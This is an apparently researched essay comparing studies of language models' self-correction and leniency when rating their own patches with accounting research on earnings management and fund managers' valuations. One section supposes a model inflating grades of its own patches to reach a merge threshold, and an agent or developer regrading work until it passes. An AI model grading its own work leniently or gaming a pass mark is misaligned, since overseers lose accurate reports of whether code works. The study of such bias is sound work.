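Another experiment suggests that labeling an answer as the model's own can matter after all. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer, often after advice from a supposed second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first choice, but only 13.1% of the time when they showed it. When they said the visible answer came from another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer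 was hidden.

These findings are compatible because the two studies used labels differently. Khullar and colleagues added a claim of authorship to text outside the model's part of the conversation, while Kumaran and colleagues attributed a visible first answer to somebody else. A label may be enough to remove the bias but not to create it. The tasks were also very different, since choosing a latitude involves much less text than writing a patch.

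More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code, and longer reasoning weakened the bias only in some cases.

### The self-correction blind spot

Models can also fail to correct an error in their own text that they would correct in somebody else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same wrong working either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right final answer. The problems ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics.

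Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning.

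These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors. Tsui blames their training data, which mostly contains polished answers. In several common training sets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples rich in such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no extra training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none.

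Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, and many were easy to spot, so the figure doesn't estimate how many real mistakes a fresh conversation would catch. When models saw their own real, uncorrected mistakes presented as a user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may not have known enough to recognize the rest, in which case presenting the text as a user's would not help.

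Tsui's comparison also changes both where the error appears and when the model can fix it. The model gets a new turn to respond to an error in a user's message, but must interrupt itself to fix one in its own reply. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and always told the model to audit its work. In some runs they also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory.

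At least one of these placements significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The best placement in each of the 10 raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false sums when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected them 86.7% of the time when they also appeared as memory. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, since in a check on one model, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

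The researchers tested each combination on only 30 tasks, which they chose because the model did not correct the claim unprompted. The final answers also changed little, because models often worked out the right result without mentioning the mistake. That may be enough for someone who only wants the answer, but a reviewer's job is to report the mistake.

### A test with verified corrections

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no sign that models defend their own drafts. It used IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions such as avoiding commas. A program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed the error without breaking another instruction. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model judged the same edit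 in a new conversation.

Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and fresh readers rejected 20.4%. The difference, authors minus fresh readers, was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). Results from a smaller pilot were also consistent with what Khullar and colleagues found about labels. Models accepted 44.3% of good edits to drafts described as their own and 43.5% of good edits to those described as another model's.

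The weakness of the main comparison is that the fresh reader always came from a different model family. Authors in all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits, but the readers' rates ranged from 8.8% for GPT-4o mini's drafts to 43.6% for Llama's. The gap between authors and readers therefore depends heavily on how readily the readers reject edits in general. If they reject unusually many, the authors could somewhat favor their own drafts and still reject fewer edits than the readers. The proper comparison would give each author its own draft again in a fresh conversation.

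### What could reconcile the results

The experiments asked models to do different things with text by different writers:

| Experiment | Who wrote the work or error | The model's task | Effect of placing it in the model's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues, own patches | The model | Rate a patch | More lenient ratings |
| Khullar and colleagues, others' patches | Another model | Rate a patch | Usually little change |
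| Tsui | Planted error | Continue the answer | Far fewer corrections |
| Chen, Su and colleagues | Planted error | Find and name the error | Usually fewer explicit corrections |
| Guey and Bougault | The model | Accept or reject an edit | No detectable resistance |

Models leave planted errors in their own part of the conversation uncorrected even though they did not write them, but they rate a patch generously only when they really wrote it. This is possibly because models rarely search their own part of the conversation for mistakes, whoever put them there. A model asked to rate a particular patch doesn't have to search for it, but can still be generous towards work it really did.

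A verified edit leaves much less room for either problem, because it points to the fault and gives an instruction that is easy to check. It may even make the model harder on its own work. Kumaran and colleagues found that when another model disagreed with Gemma's hidden first answer, Gemma's confidence fell about 2.6 times as much as it should have. A proposed edit is a mild form of disagreement, so a model that overlooks its own mistake may still readily accept a correction. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by giving the same models the same drafts and varying only the question.

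A fault's position in a chain of AI agents can also make the agents falsely appear to excuse themselves. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes chains of agents, divided among imaginary companies, that tried to trace a fault to its source. In chains with six companies, GPT agents were right 6.1% of the time when the fault began in their own company and 37.2% when it began elsewhere. But accuracy varied just as widely with the fault's position when there was only one company, and the gap between own-company and other faults disappeared once the researchers compared matching positions.

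### Does a fresh conversation find more mistakes?

If leniency comes from the conversation, reviewing the work in a new one should help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified. A fresh review scored 28.6%, clearly better than a second review in the original conversation (21.7%), but not significantly better than a single review there (27.1%). An earlier version of the paper also reported an advantage over the single review, but it disappeared after Song excluded a run with unverifiable records. The fresh review and the single review each found little more than a quarter of the errors.

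Self-review can still help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed its own draft programs without being able to run them, and the share that passed the tests rose from 71.6% to 84.5%. Reviews did not improve Claude Opus 4.7's drafts, and the harmful reviews replaced working programs with broken ones.

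## How do researchers find managers' discretion in reported profits?

Accounting researchers estimate what a company's accounts would normally have looked like and compare that with what its managers published. They rely on estimates because they can't rerun the company's year with a manager who has nothing to gain from the result, whereas a developer can move a patch to a new conversation and ask the same model to judge it again. Researchers also check when the gaps appear, because gaps that occur mainly when managers stand to gain are harder to attribute to chance.

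### Predicting normal accruals

Researchers mostly look at accruals. Some accruals follow from accounting rules and the nature of the business, such as depreciation on a factory. Managers choose the others, which are called discretionary. Published accounts show only the total, so researchers predict the normal part and label the remainder discretionary. That remainder also includes everything else the prediction missed.

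Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, applied this idea to American firms that stood to gain from protection against foreign competitors. The US International Trade Commission was investigating whether to recommend that protection, which gave managers an unusual reason to make their firms look unprofitable. Jones found that discretionary accruals lowered profits in the year the commission completed its investigation.

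The Jones model predicts a firm's accruals from its size, its change in revenue and its fixed assets. With A standing for total assets at the start of the year, the formula is:

Predicted accruals ÷ A = α₁ × (1 ÷ A) + α₂ × (change in revenue ÷ A) + α₃ × (property, plant and equipment ÷ A)

Dividing by assets puts large and small years on the same scale. The formula includes revenue because a growing firm usually has more unpaid customer bills and more stock in its warehouse, both of which count as accruals. It includes property, plant and equipment to account for depreciation, which lowers accruals, so α₃ is normally negative. Researchers use regression to find the three coefficients that best fit the firm's accruals in other years, then apply the formula to the year they are studying.

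Suppose a firm starts the year with $100 million in assets and has $50 million of property, plant and equipment. Its revenue rises by $20 million. Unpaid customer bills and inventory together grow by $9 million, the firm's own unpaid bills grow by $4 million, and depreciation is $6 million. Total accruals are 9 − 4 − 6 = −$1 million. The firm takes in $11 million of cash from its operations, so it reports a profit of 11 − 1 = $10 million.

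If the regression on earlier years gave coefficients of $1 million, 0.10 and −0.12, the calculation would be:

| | Calculation ($ million) | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Size term | 1 ÷ 100 | +1% |
| Revenue growth | 0.10 × 20 ÷ 100 | +2% |
| Property, plant and equipment | −0.12 × 50 ÷ 100 | −6% |
| Predicted accruals | | −3% |
| Actual accruals | −1 ÷ 100 | −1% |
| Discretionary accruals | −1% − (−3%) | +2% |

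Two per cent of assets is $2 million, so the model attributes a fifth of the firm's profit to its managers' discretion.

This version can miss part of the manipulation when managers inflate sales. Recording next year's sales early raises this year's revenue, which also raises predicted accruals. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995) therefore tested a modified Jones model that subtracts the growth in unpaid customer bills from the growth in revenue. If customers still owe $5 million of the firm's extra $20 million in revenue, only $15 million counts. Predicted accruals fall to −3.5% of assets and discretionary accruals rise to $2.5 million, a quarter of profit. But the change also makes honest growth in credit sales look suspicious.

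The modified model became the usual choice, but nobody knows the correct formula for normal accruals. In the example, switching formulas raised the apparent discretion by a quarter, although nothing about the firm had changed. *Accounting for uncertainty* (2021) proposes averaging the estimates from several models instead of relying on one.

### How often the models err

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested whether five models could detect manipulation without also reporting it where there was none. They applied the models to years in which they had altered the accounts by a known amount, and to randomly chosen years, in which there was no particular reason to expect manipulation. *Earnings management*, a chapter in an online textbook of accounting research, repeats much of this exercise with data from 1950 to 1991.

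The textbook version picks one year at random from each of 1,000 firms and tests whether its discretionary accruals are unusually high or low. The tests should raise a false alarm 5% of the time in each direction:

| Model | How it predicts accruals | False alarms, profit too high | False alarms, profit too low | Middle half of estimates, as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healy | Average of the firm's other years | 5.0% | 4.7% | −5.4% to +4.4% |
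| DeAngelo | Same as the previous year | 5.0% | 6.1% | −6.5% to +7.2% |
| Industry | From the industry's median | 4.9% | 4.9% | −5.3% to +4.3% |
| Jones | Size, revenue and fixed assets | 7.8% | 9.4% | −5.5% to +4.4% |
| Modified Jones | As Jones, less unpaid sales | 8.2% | 9.0% | −5.4% to +4.3% |

The extra false alarms from the two Jones models may come from the way the textbook tests them. A regression fits the years used to estimate it better than it fits a new year, so an ordinary error in the new year can look too big to be chance. Dechow and colleagues corrected for this in their original tests.

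The last column is more worrying. Half of these randomly chosen years had estimates outside the range shown, so a discretionary accrual of 5% of assets is quite ordinary, and the invented firm's 2% would not stand out.

Real cases of manipulation can be smaller still. In December 1993, the contact lens division of Bausch and Lomb shipped large quantities of lenses to distributors shortly before year-end, and some employees gave the distributors unauthorised rights to return them. According to the SEC, the company overstated its profit for the year by at least $17.6 million, or 11%. That was roughly 0.7% of its assets, which were about $2.5 billion. The typical margin of uncertainty (standard error) in the textbook's Jones estimates was about 7% of assets, ten times as large. When *Earnings management* adds artificial manipulation to the accounts, the models generally detect well under half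 of cases smaller than 10% of assets.

Researchers can still detect a shared overstatement by averaging over many firms. If each firm's estimate has an independent error of 7% of assets, the average over 400 firms has an error of 7% ÷ √400, or 0.35%. Researchers could then detect an overstatement of 0.7% of assets shared by the whole group. The method is therefore better at showing whether managers with a certain incentive tend to inflate profits than whether a particular manager did.

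But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the firms share. Dechow and colleagues found that the models wrongly flagged too many firms with extremely good or bad results, and firms whose managers have strong incentives often have unusual results. A firm seeking protection from imports, for example, is probably having a bad year. Growth causes a similar problem in quarterly accounts. *The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices* (Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, 2017) showed that accruals do not rise in a straight line with growth, so the usual models can misclassify the normal accruals of growing firms as manipulation.

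Managers can also change the business instead of the accounts. Without breaking any accounting rule, a firm that needs higher sales in December may persuade customers to take January's deliveries early. If the customers pay at once, cash rises along with profit, and there may be no unusual accrual for researchers to find.

### Why managers sometimes lower profits

Early studies of bonuses assumed that managers paid according to profit would always try to report more of it. Their results conflicted. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, argued that the studies had overlooked the contracts' details. Standard Oil of California's 1980 plan, for instance, set aside for bonuses 2% of income above a floor of 6% of the capital invested, and nothing if income fell below that floor. Other plans also had a cap, so profit above a certain level earned managers nothing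 more.

Take a plan that pays managers 10% of profit above $50 million and stops counting at $80 million. The managers can use accruals to move up to $10 million into or out of this year, but the adjustment reverses next year. Healy's theory predicts the following:

| Profit before discretion | Reported profit | Bonus this year | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $20 million | $0 | The floor is out of reach, so they save profit for next year |
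| $60 million | $70 million | $2 million | More profit now brings a larger bonus sooner |
| $75 million | $80 million | $3 million | They stop exactly at the cap |
| $95 million | $85 million | $3 million | Profit above the cap earns nothing, so they save some |

Accountants call the first case "taking a bath". The managers will miss the bonus anyway, so they might as well record every expense they can and start the next year with an advantage. The choice is harder at $45 million. The managers could report $55 million and collect $500,000 now, but they would start next year $10 million behind. Their decision depends on what they expect next year and how much risk they will accept.

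Healy tested this on 1,527 company-years from 94 large American industrial companies between 1930 and 1980. Changes in inventory (unsold stock) fitted the theory well. They added to profit in 80% of the years in which managers were between the floor and any cap, but in only 59% of years below the floor and 69% of years above the cap. The evidence was more mixed for plans with a floor and no cap. Average accruals were lower below the floor, at −3.7% of assets against −1.6% above it, but the proportion of negative accruals was slightly smaller, contrary to the prediction.

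Some of this has innocent explanations. If a firm's accruals fall for ordinary business reasons, its reported profit falls too, so the firm is more likely to land in the group below the floor. At the other end, an unexpected rise in demand reduces inventory and brings in cash, so inventory accruals drop just as the managers approach their cap.

To deal with the second problem, Healy sorted the company-years into ten groups by cash flow and compared firms with different contracts within each group. In nine of the ten, firms that had reached a cap had lower accruals than firms without one. When firms with a cap had not reached it, their accruals were higher than those of firms without one, again in nine of the ten groups, as one would expect if managers were bringing back profit they had saved earlier. A surge in demand should affect both kinds of firm, so it can't easily explain this pattern.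 Firms that adopt caps could still differ from the others in some way that affects their accruals.

The evidence on taking a bath has held up less well. According to *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, in 1995 Holthausen and colleagues could not replicate all of Healy's findings, and Gaver and colleagues found the opposite pattern, which suggested that managers smooth profits by raising them in poor years instead of lowering them further. The general point about contracts still holds, because a researcher who looks only for inflated profits will miss managers who gain by reporting less.

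### The missing small losses

Another method looks at how profits are distributed across firms, so researchers don't have to predict each firm's accruals. If profits depend on thousands of ordinary business events, the number of firms should change gradually from one level of profit to the next, with no obvious business reason for a sharp jump at exactly zero. But Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few firms with small losses and unusually many with small profits. They found the same pattern around the previous year's profit, with unusually few small decreases and unusually many small increases.

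Suppose researchers sort firms into bands by profit as a percentage of the firm's market value:

| Profit | Firms observed | Firms expected from a smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| −2% to −1% | 100 | 100 |
| −1% to 0% | 70 | 120 |
| 0% to 1% | 190 | 140 |
| 1% to 2% | 160 | 160 |

There are 50 fewer small losses than the smooth curve implies, and 50 more small profits. If managers moved those firms across the line, then 50 of the 120 firms heading for a small loss, or 42%, avoided reporting one. That estimate depends on the smooth curve being right and on the width of the bands, because wide bands can hide a jump and narrow ones contain too few firms to give a reliable count.

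Burgstahler and Dichev found evidence that firms used both operating cash flow and changes in working capital (short-term items such as stock and unpaid bills) to report increases in profit. They suggested two reasons why zero might matter so much. Lenders, suppliers and others who deal with a firm may save effort by asking only whether it made a profit. Or, as prospect theory holds, people may judge results against a reference point and mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size.

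Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that researchers' own methods, such as dividing earnings by share price, could create the jump. Suppose one firm earns 10 cents a share and has a share price of $20, while another loses 10 cents a share and has a price of $5. Divided by share price, the profit becomes 0.5% and the loss becomes 2%, which pushes the second firm out of the small-loss band. If investors generally pay less for firms that lose money, this will happen often, and small losses will seem to be missing even if no manager has changed the reported figures.

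Sample selection can have the same effect. If a study includes only firms that financial analysts follow, and analysts are less likely to follow firms with small losses, the data will underrepresent those firms. Other researchers have pointed to taxes, which reduce profits and so bring profitable firms closer to zero. Van der Stede (2015), in *Evidence suggests that firms set targets to avoid small losses*, raises the possibility that, if firms set internal targets just above zero, some of the extra small profits come from managers who worked harder or cut costs to reach them.

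The dispute has continued for two decades. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) defended the original interpretation against Durtschi and Easton, partly by citing surveys of managers. Degiannakis and colleagues (2023), in *An alternative approach to detect earnings management*, developed a different test for jumps and also concluded that scaling and sampling were not responsible. On the other side, firms with small losses have positive discretionary accruals on average, as one might expect of firms with small profits. Either the accrual models are too weak to distinguish the two groups, or accruals are not what moves firms from a small loss to a small profit.

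The jump is therefore good evidence that something happens at zero, but its size is a poor measure of manipulation. A change in regulation offers a better test than the shape of the distribution alone. If the jump shrinks after authorities tighten the rules, and researchers scale profits and select firms the same way as before, managers' behaviour is the more likely cause.

### What finance chiefs say

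Surveys can reveal motives that the accounts do not show. The executives surveyed by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) in *The Economic Implications* thought it very important to meet profit benchmarks, because they believed this built credibility with investors and supported the share price. They described a conflict between delivering this period's profit and making the best long-run investments for the firm. According to Burgstahler and Chuk, the survey also showed that managers would accept real costs to meet a benchmark.

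The survey also suggests why missing a target by a cent or two can make the share price fall steeply. If investors believe that most firms can "find the money" to close a small gap, they may conclude that a firm that misses has hidden problems. An honest manager who leaves the accounts alone and misses by one cent then looks the same to them as one who tried everything and still fell short.

In a later survey by Dichev and colleagues (2013), which Burgstahler and Chuk also cite, 99.4% of chief financial officers believed that at least some firms manage earnings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even an officer who thought that one firm in a thousand did so would agree. People are probably more candid about other firms than about their own, but they also know less about them. The answers make it implausible that every jump and odd accrual is a statistical accident, but we can't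 use them to work out how much of a particular firm's profit to doubt.

### Looking for discretion in a model's grades

Researchers could study the grades a model gives its own patches in the same way, by predicting each grade from the patch's length, the difficulty of the task and the grades other models gave it. If the predicted grade is 6.5 and the model gives its patch 8, the extra 1.5 points might be leniency. They might also reflect something the model learned while writing the patch, or a feature of good patches that the prediction left out. As with accruals, one such gap is weak evidence of leniency, and an average over hundreds of patches is stronger evidence only if the predictions are not all wrong in the same direction.

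That shared error can be large. Without Roytburg and colleagues' control for hard questions, a researcher would have mistaken the judges' difficulty with those questions for bias, much as a researcher using an accrual model can mistake a firm's growth for manipulation. Using other models' grades as the baseline is also risky, because those models may overrate the same kinds of work. The baseline would then include the leniency researchers are trying to detect.

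AI researchers have two advantages, though. They can often run a test to find out whether a patch works, and they can have the model grade the same patch again after changing one condition. Accounting researchers have a different advantage, which is that an inflated accrual eventually reverses. Nothing automatically reverses an inflated grade, so a model can grade every patch two points too high indefinitely unless somebody compares its grades with what happened afterwards.

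A cluster of scores at a pass mark deserves the same suspicion as a cluster of profits just above zero. If a developer merges any patch that a model rates 7 or higher, and the records contain many 7s and hardly any 6s, the model may be raising borderline patches to the pass mark. But it may also use 7 more often than 6 whatever the pass mark is, or the scoring instructions may describe a 7 in terms that fit most patches. The developer can check by having the model grade the same patches with a pass mark of 8 and no other change. If the cluster moves to 8, the pass mark caused it. Accounting researchers cannot run the equivalent test because they cannot change the point that separates profit from loss.

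Even if grades cluster at the pass mark and the cluster moves when the mark does, a lenient judge may not be the cause. If the pass mark is 7, an agent that revises its patch until it passes will produce many 7s, and some of those revisions will be real improvements. A developer who has the same patch regraded until it gets a 7 will also produce many 7s, without any improvement in the code. To tell these explanations apart, the developer needs to keep every version and every grade, including the failures, and test whether the patches that passed work.

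## How accurate are fund managers' valuations of their own holdings?

Fund managers mostly report an asset's market price when it has one. Their valuations of other assets seem reasonable on average, but there is evidence that some managers inflate them while asking investors for more money. Researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

### Shares with a known price

Researchers who study accruals have to estimate what an honest figure would have been, but they can look up the price of a listed share. American investment firms that manage more than $100 million of listed shares and similar securities must send the SEC a list of their holdings every quarter, with each holding valued at its closing price on the quarter's last trading day.

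Cici, Kempf and Puetz (2013), in *The Valuation of Hedge Funds' Equity Positions*, checked whether the managers of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, followed this instruction. They examined 2,249,719 positions reported by 864 management firms, known as advisers, between 1999 and 2008. A position is one adviser's holding of one company's shares at the end of a quarter. For each position they calculated:

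Valuation deviation = (reported value − shares held × closing price) ÷ (shares held × closing price)

An adviser with 10,000 shares that closed at $20 each should report a value of $200,000. If it reports $206,000, the deviation is $6,000 ÷ $200,000, or 3%. The researchers ignored gaps of less than $1,000, which could come from rounding. They also dropped the most extreme 5% of deviations as probable data errors. This may also have removed some deliberate misvaluations.

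About 7% of positions differed from the closing price, and large gaps were rare:

| Gap from the closing price | Valued too high | Valued too low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.14% | 3.64% | 6.78% |
| 5% or more | 0.43% | 0.50% | 0.93% |
| 10% or more | 0.23% | 0.26% | 0.49% |

Hedge fund advisers as a group therefore did not inflate the value of their holdings. But an adviser who raises values in bad quarters and lowers them in good ones would also produce an even split, so Cici and colleagues checked when the deviations occurred.

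The researchers first considered two innocent explanations for the deviations. One was that if a share last traded in the morning, its closing price may be out of date by the evening, so an adviser may prefer an estimate. They sorted the shares into ten groups by ease of trading. Deviations were most common in the group that was hardest to trade, affecting 9.99% of positions, but they also affected 6.94% in the easiest group. Because hedge funds mostly held easily traded shares, the easiest group contained about 55,000 deviations and the hardest about 4,000.

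The other possible explanation is that advisers bought their prices from data vendors who recorded them at slightly different times. This would matter most for shares whose prices moved a lot during the day. Deviations were somewhat more common for such shares, but the rate varied only from 5.82% to 7.44% of positions across ten groups. Neither explanation accounts for most of the deviations, though there may be other harmless causes.

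Advisers tended to value shares too high after a poor year and too low after a good one. This held only for advisers who reported their returns to commercial databases, where prospective investors compare funds. At the time, American rules barred hedge funds from advertising to the public, so a database was the best way to publicize good returns.

The effect was very small, however. Among advisers who used the databases, the percentage of positions valued too high minus the percentage valued too low was about 0.3 points higher when returns were 20 percentage points lower. The average portfolio held 125 different shares, so this amounts to less than half of one holding. Past returns explained less than 1% of the variation in this measure.

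Cici and colleagues also followed 38 advisers who joined a database during the period. Before joining, their share of deviating positions was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of advisers who never joined, and afterwards it was 9.0 points higher. The increase was just short of statistically significant by the usual standard, but it was clearly significant when the advisers' ranks were compared. Advisers choose when to join, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the kind of shares they held.

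Advisers with more deviations also reported smoother returns and fewer small losses than expected. This suggests that the habits visible in the SEC filings carried over to the figures investors saw, but Cici and colleagues could not compare the two sets of valuations directly.

In 5,657 further cases, the share had not traded on the day of the report. The researchers used the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' quotes as the benchmark, and 70% of the advisers' valuations differed from it. Honest managers' valuations will also differ from a benchmark like that, so researchers need a different test for assets that never trade.

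### Private equity and the next fund

A private equity manager's valuations can be tested against sale prices when the fund sells its companies. A manager typically invests a fund's money over five or six years and takes at least ten years to finish selling. Managers usually try to raise their next fund while many of the companies are still unsold. This fundraising matters a great deal to them, because a manager can expect to earn about as much from future funds as from the current one, according to research cited by Brown and colleagues.

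An inflated value becomes harder to sustain as the fund sells its holdings. A manager who values $10 million of companies at $11 million overstates them by 10%. If the manager then sells a quarter of them for their true value of $2.5 million, avoiding a reported loss means valuing the remaining $7.5 million at $8.5 million, which is 13% too high. Once only $2.5 million of companies remain, the manager must value them at $3.5 million, which is 40% too high. If managers inflate values while raising money, their reported returns should therefore be poor later.

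Brown and colleagues looked for this pattern in 997 buyout funds, which buy established companies, and 1,074 venture funds, which invest in young ones. Their data came from more than 200 institutional investors, so managers could not leave out their failures. The researchers compared each fund's reported returns with the stock market's during the three years before and after the manager's next fund first collected money. If there was no next fund, they used a date about three years before the fund's last report, when the manager was probably making a final attempt to raise one.

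Managers who raised another fund continued to report above-market returns on average, although by a smaller margin than before. Managers who did not raise one reported rising returns before the assumed date and below-market returns afterwards. Inflated valuations would produce this pattern, but if these managers did inflate their values, it did not win them a new fund.

A second test estimated a manager's chances of raising another fund. About 87% of buyout managers and 83% of venture managers succeeded. Being in the top third of similar funds raised the chance by 8 to 12 percentage points, and a later decline in performance relative to the market lowered it by roughly as much. A recent rise in reported returns also lowered the chance, but by less if the fund had paid out a lot of cash in the same year. Investors can check a cash payment, so it is more convincing than a higher estimate of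 the fund's value.

Some investors also check the estimates. Brown and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 investors in which over 90% calculated their own measure of a manager's past performance, and 30% estimated the value of unsold holdings themselves.

The strongest funds seemed to report values that were too low. For each percentage point that a buyout fund's annual return to date was above the typical similar fund's, its reported return in the next quarter was about 0.2 points lower. Funds that were behind caught up in the same way, and the pattern grew stronger the longer a manager went without raising another fund. After about seven years, when sale prices were replacing estimates, the leading funds pulled ahead again. Portfolios of comparable listed shares showed little sign of this pattern, so ordinary market movements probably did not cause it.

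A successful manager has a reason to value holdings cautiously. If the fund reports the highest value it can defend and then has bad luck, investors may conclude that the manager exaggerated. A manager with a failing fund has less reputation to protect and may go out of business without new money.

Brown and colleagues conclude that investors detect much of the manipulation, but they infer this from which managers raised money. Investors may have turned managers away because their companies were weak, without noticing anything wrong with the valuations. Some of these managers may have valued their companies honestly and then had bad luck. And for managers who never raised another fund, the researchers had to assume when they had tried to raise one.

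### Inflated estimates or bad purchases?

A fund's reported value can peak around fundraising even if the manager never inflates an estimate. Suppose a fund owns one company, which it correctly values at $150 million. Just before raising new money, the manager hurriedly buys a second company for $135 million, though it is worth only $100 million, and records it at the purchase price. The fund reports $285 million while raising money and $250 million once the overpayment becomes clear.

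Huether (2019), in *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?*, argues that some valuations are high during fundraising because managers overpaid for the companies. Earlier researchers had mostly used totals for whole funds, but Huether examined 2,451 individual investments by 121 American buyout funds. Only recent purchases by managers with weak reputations fell markedly in value after fundraising. During fundraising, managers valued companies bought within the past year about 35 percentage points higher than comparable companies in funds that were not raising money. But managers under pressure had also paid about 35% too much for such companies, which would explain the gap.

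The pressure arises because investors are reluctant to commit to a new fund while much of the old one's money is unspent. Huether found that less reputable managers invested the first 35% of their money more slowly than others and the next 35% faster. Valuations of companies these managers had owned for more than a year were not noticeably inflated, although an old purchase price constrains a valuation less than a recent one does. The version published in 2022 reaches the same conclusion.

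If Huether is right, stricter valuation rules would do little to remove the peak, but an investor who relied on the total would still have seen a figure that was too high. Both explanations may be correct, because Brown and colleagues found their clearest sign of inflated valuations among managers who never raised another fund.

Institutional Investor's *Here's More Evidence That Private Equity Managers Inflate Fund Values* reports later work by Brian Baik of Harvard Business School, who found that less reputable firms inflated their funds' values while raising money. Baik studied the assumptions behind the valuations, such as the multiple, the number a manager multiplies a company's profit by to estimate its value. A company with a profit of $10 million is worth $80 million at a multiple of eight and $90 million at nine, and both may be easy to defend.

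### Do the estimates follow the business?

Managers' estimates may be good in general, even if some managers exaggerate at certain times. *Reliability and Relevance of Fair Values* (Ferreira, Kräussl and colleagues, 2018) compared managers' valuations of British private companies with the accounts those companies have to publish. It covered private equity funds whose own shares trade on the stock market, from 2005 to 2014. A fund that values a 40% stake in a company at £20 million is valuing the whole company at £50 million. The paper measured how these whole-company values changed with a company's profit and its book value, meaning its recorded assets less its debts.

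Managers gave profit and book value about as much weight as stock market investors do in pricing listed companies. They gave profit less weight when a company had no market price, so they don't seem to have simply copied the market's formula. These results are reassuring about the typical valuation, but managers could still have moderately overstated values. If every manager added 10% to every value, both weights would rise by only 10%, which would be hard to notice when comparing them with those in other studies.

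Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether investors distrusted the managers. Funds whose managers tended to value companies above what the accounts implied did not have lower share prices, relative to their reported assets, than other funds. Investors may have thought the managers knew something the accounts left out, or they may not have noticed the higher valuations.

Jenkinson and colleagues, whose work Ferreira and colleagues summarise, provide more direct evidence. They compared funds' reported values with the cash that the holdings eventually produced, adjusted for the delay. On average, the two figures converged early in a fund's life.

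An honest value can still mislead if it is old. In *Discretionary NAVs*, Cederburg and Stoughton (2018) studied 152 American mutual funds with stakes in 314 private companies. The funds often left their valuations of private companies unchanged for long periods, and some fund groups revised theirs after others had. BlackRock's revisions tended to follow Hartford's, for example, so an outsider could partly predict them. Investors can buy or sell mutual fund shares every day at the reported net asset value. If a fund reports $10 a share when its holdings are worth $10.50, anyone who buys at $10 gains at the expense of the existing investors. Cederburg and Stoughton found that investors appeared to move money before predictable revisions.

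These funds also reported higher returns on private companies when the rest of their portfolio was beating its benchmark. Hedge fund advisers instead raised values after poor results. In Cederburg and Stoughton's model, new money goes disproportionately to the best performers, so a fund that is already doing well gains more from looking even better. A researcher who assumed that managers always use their discretion to hide bad results would have misread the first group.

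Some investors may even welcome a distorted value. Jackson, in *Catering and Return Manipulation in Private Equity*, reports that managers of private real estate funds overstate returns when they manage a larger share of their investors' assets. The results do not fit theories in which investors are fooled or punish the manager. Jackson instead proposes that some people who invest for an institution get "phony happiness" from high, smooth returns because of conflicts of interest within their organisations. If so, Brown and colleagues' finding that exaggeration doesn't help managers may not apply to every kind of private fund.

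### Private credit in 2026

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, and their loans rarely trade. But several funds often share the same loan, so anyone can compare their valuations of it. This is easiest with business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend to businesses and publish a value for each loan every quarter.

CreditSights, a research firm, describes an extreme case involving the software company Pluralsight. At the end of March 2024, Golub Capital valued Pluralsight's debt at 97 cents on the dollar and Blue Owl Capital valued it at 83. The valuations were 14 cents apart, so at least one was wrong by seven cents or more. The gap among business development companies had narrowed to eight cents by the end of June, and lenders took control of Pluralsight in August.

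It isn't clear how typical this was. The rating agency KBRA examined a sample of BDC loans in 2024 and argued, in *Private Credit*, that such cases are isolated and don't justify broader conclusions. PIMCO's *Daily Pricing Is Not Daily Liquidity* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that managers can value the same loan five or even ten cents apart because they use different inputs and nobody has to trade at the stated price. More frequent estimates wouldn't solve this, because a manager can run the same model every day. PIMCO is a large bond investor with a commercial interest in the debate, but its point about trading also explains why listed shares are easier to value.

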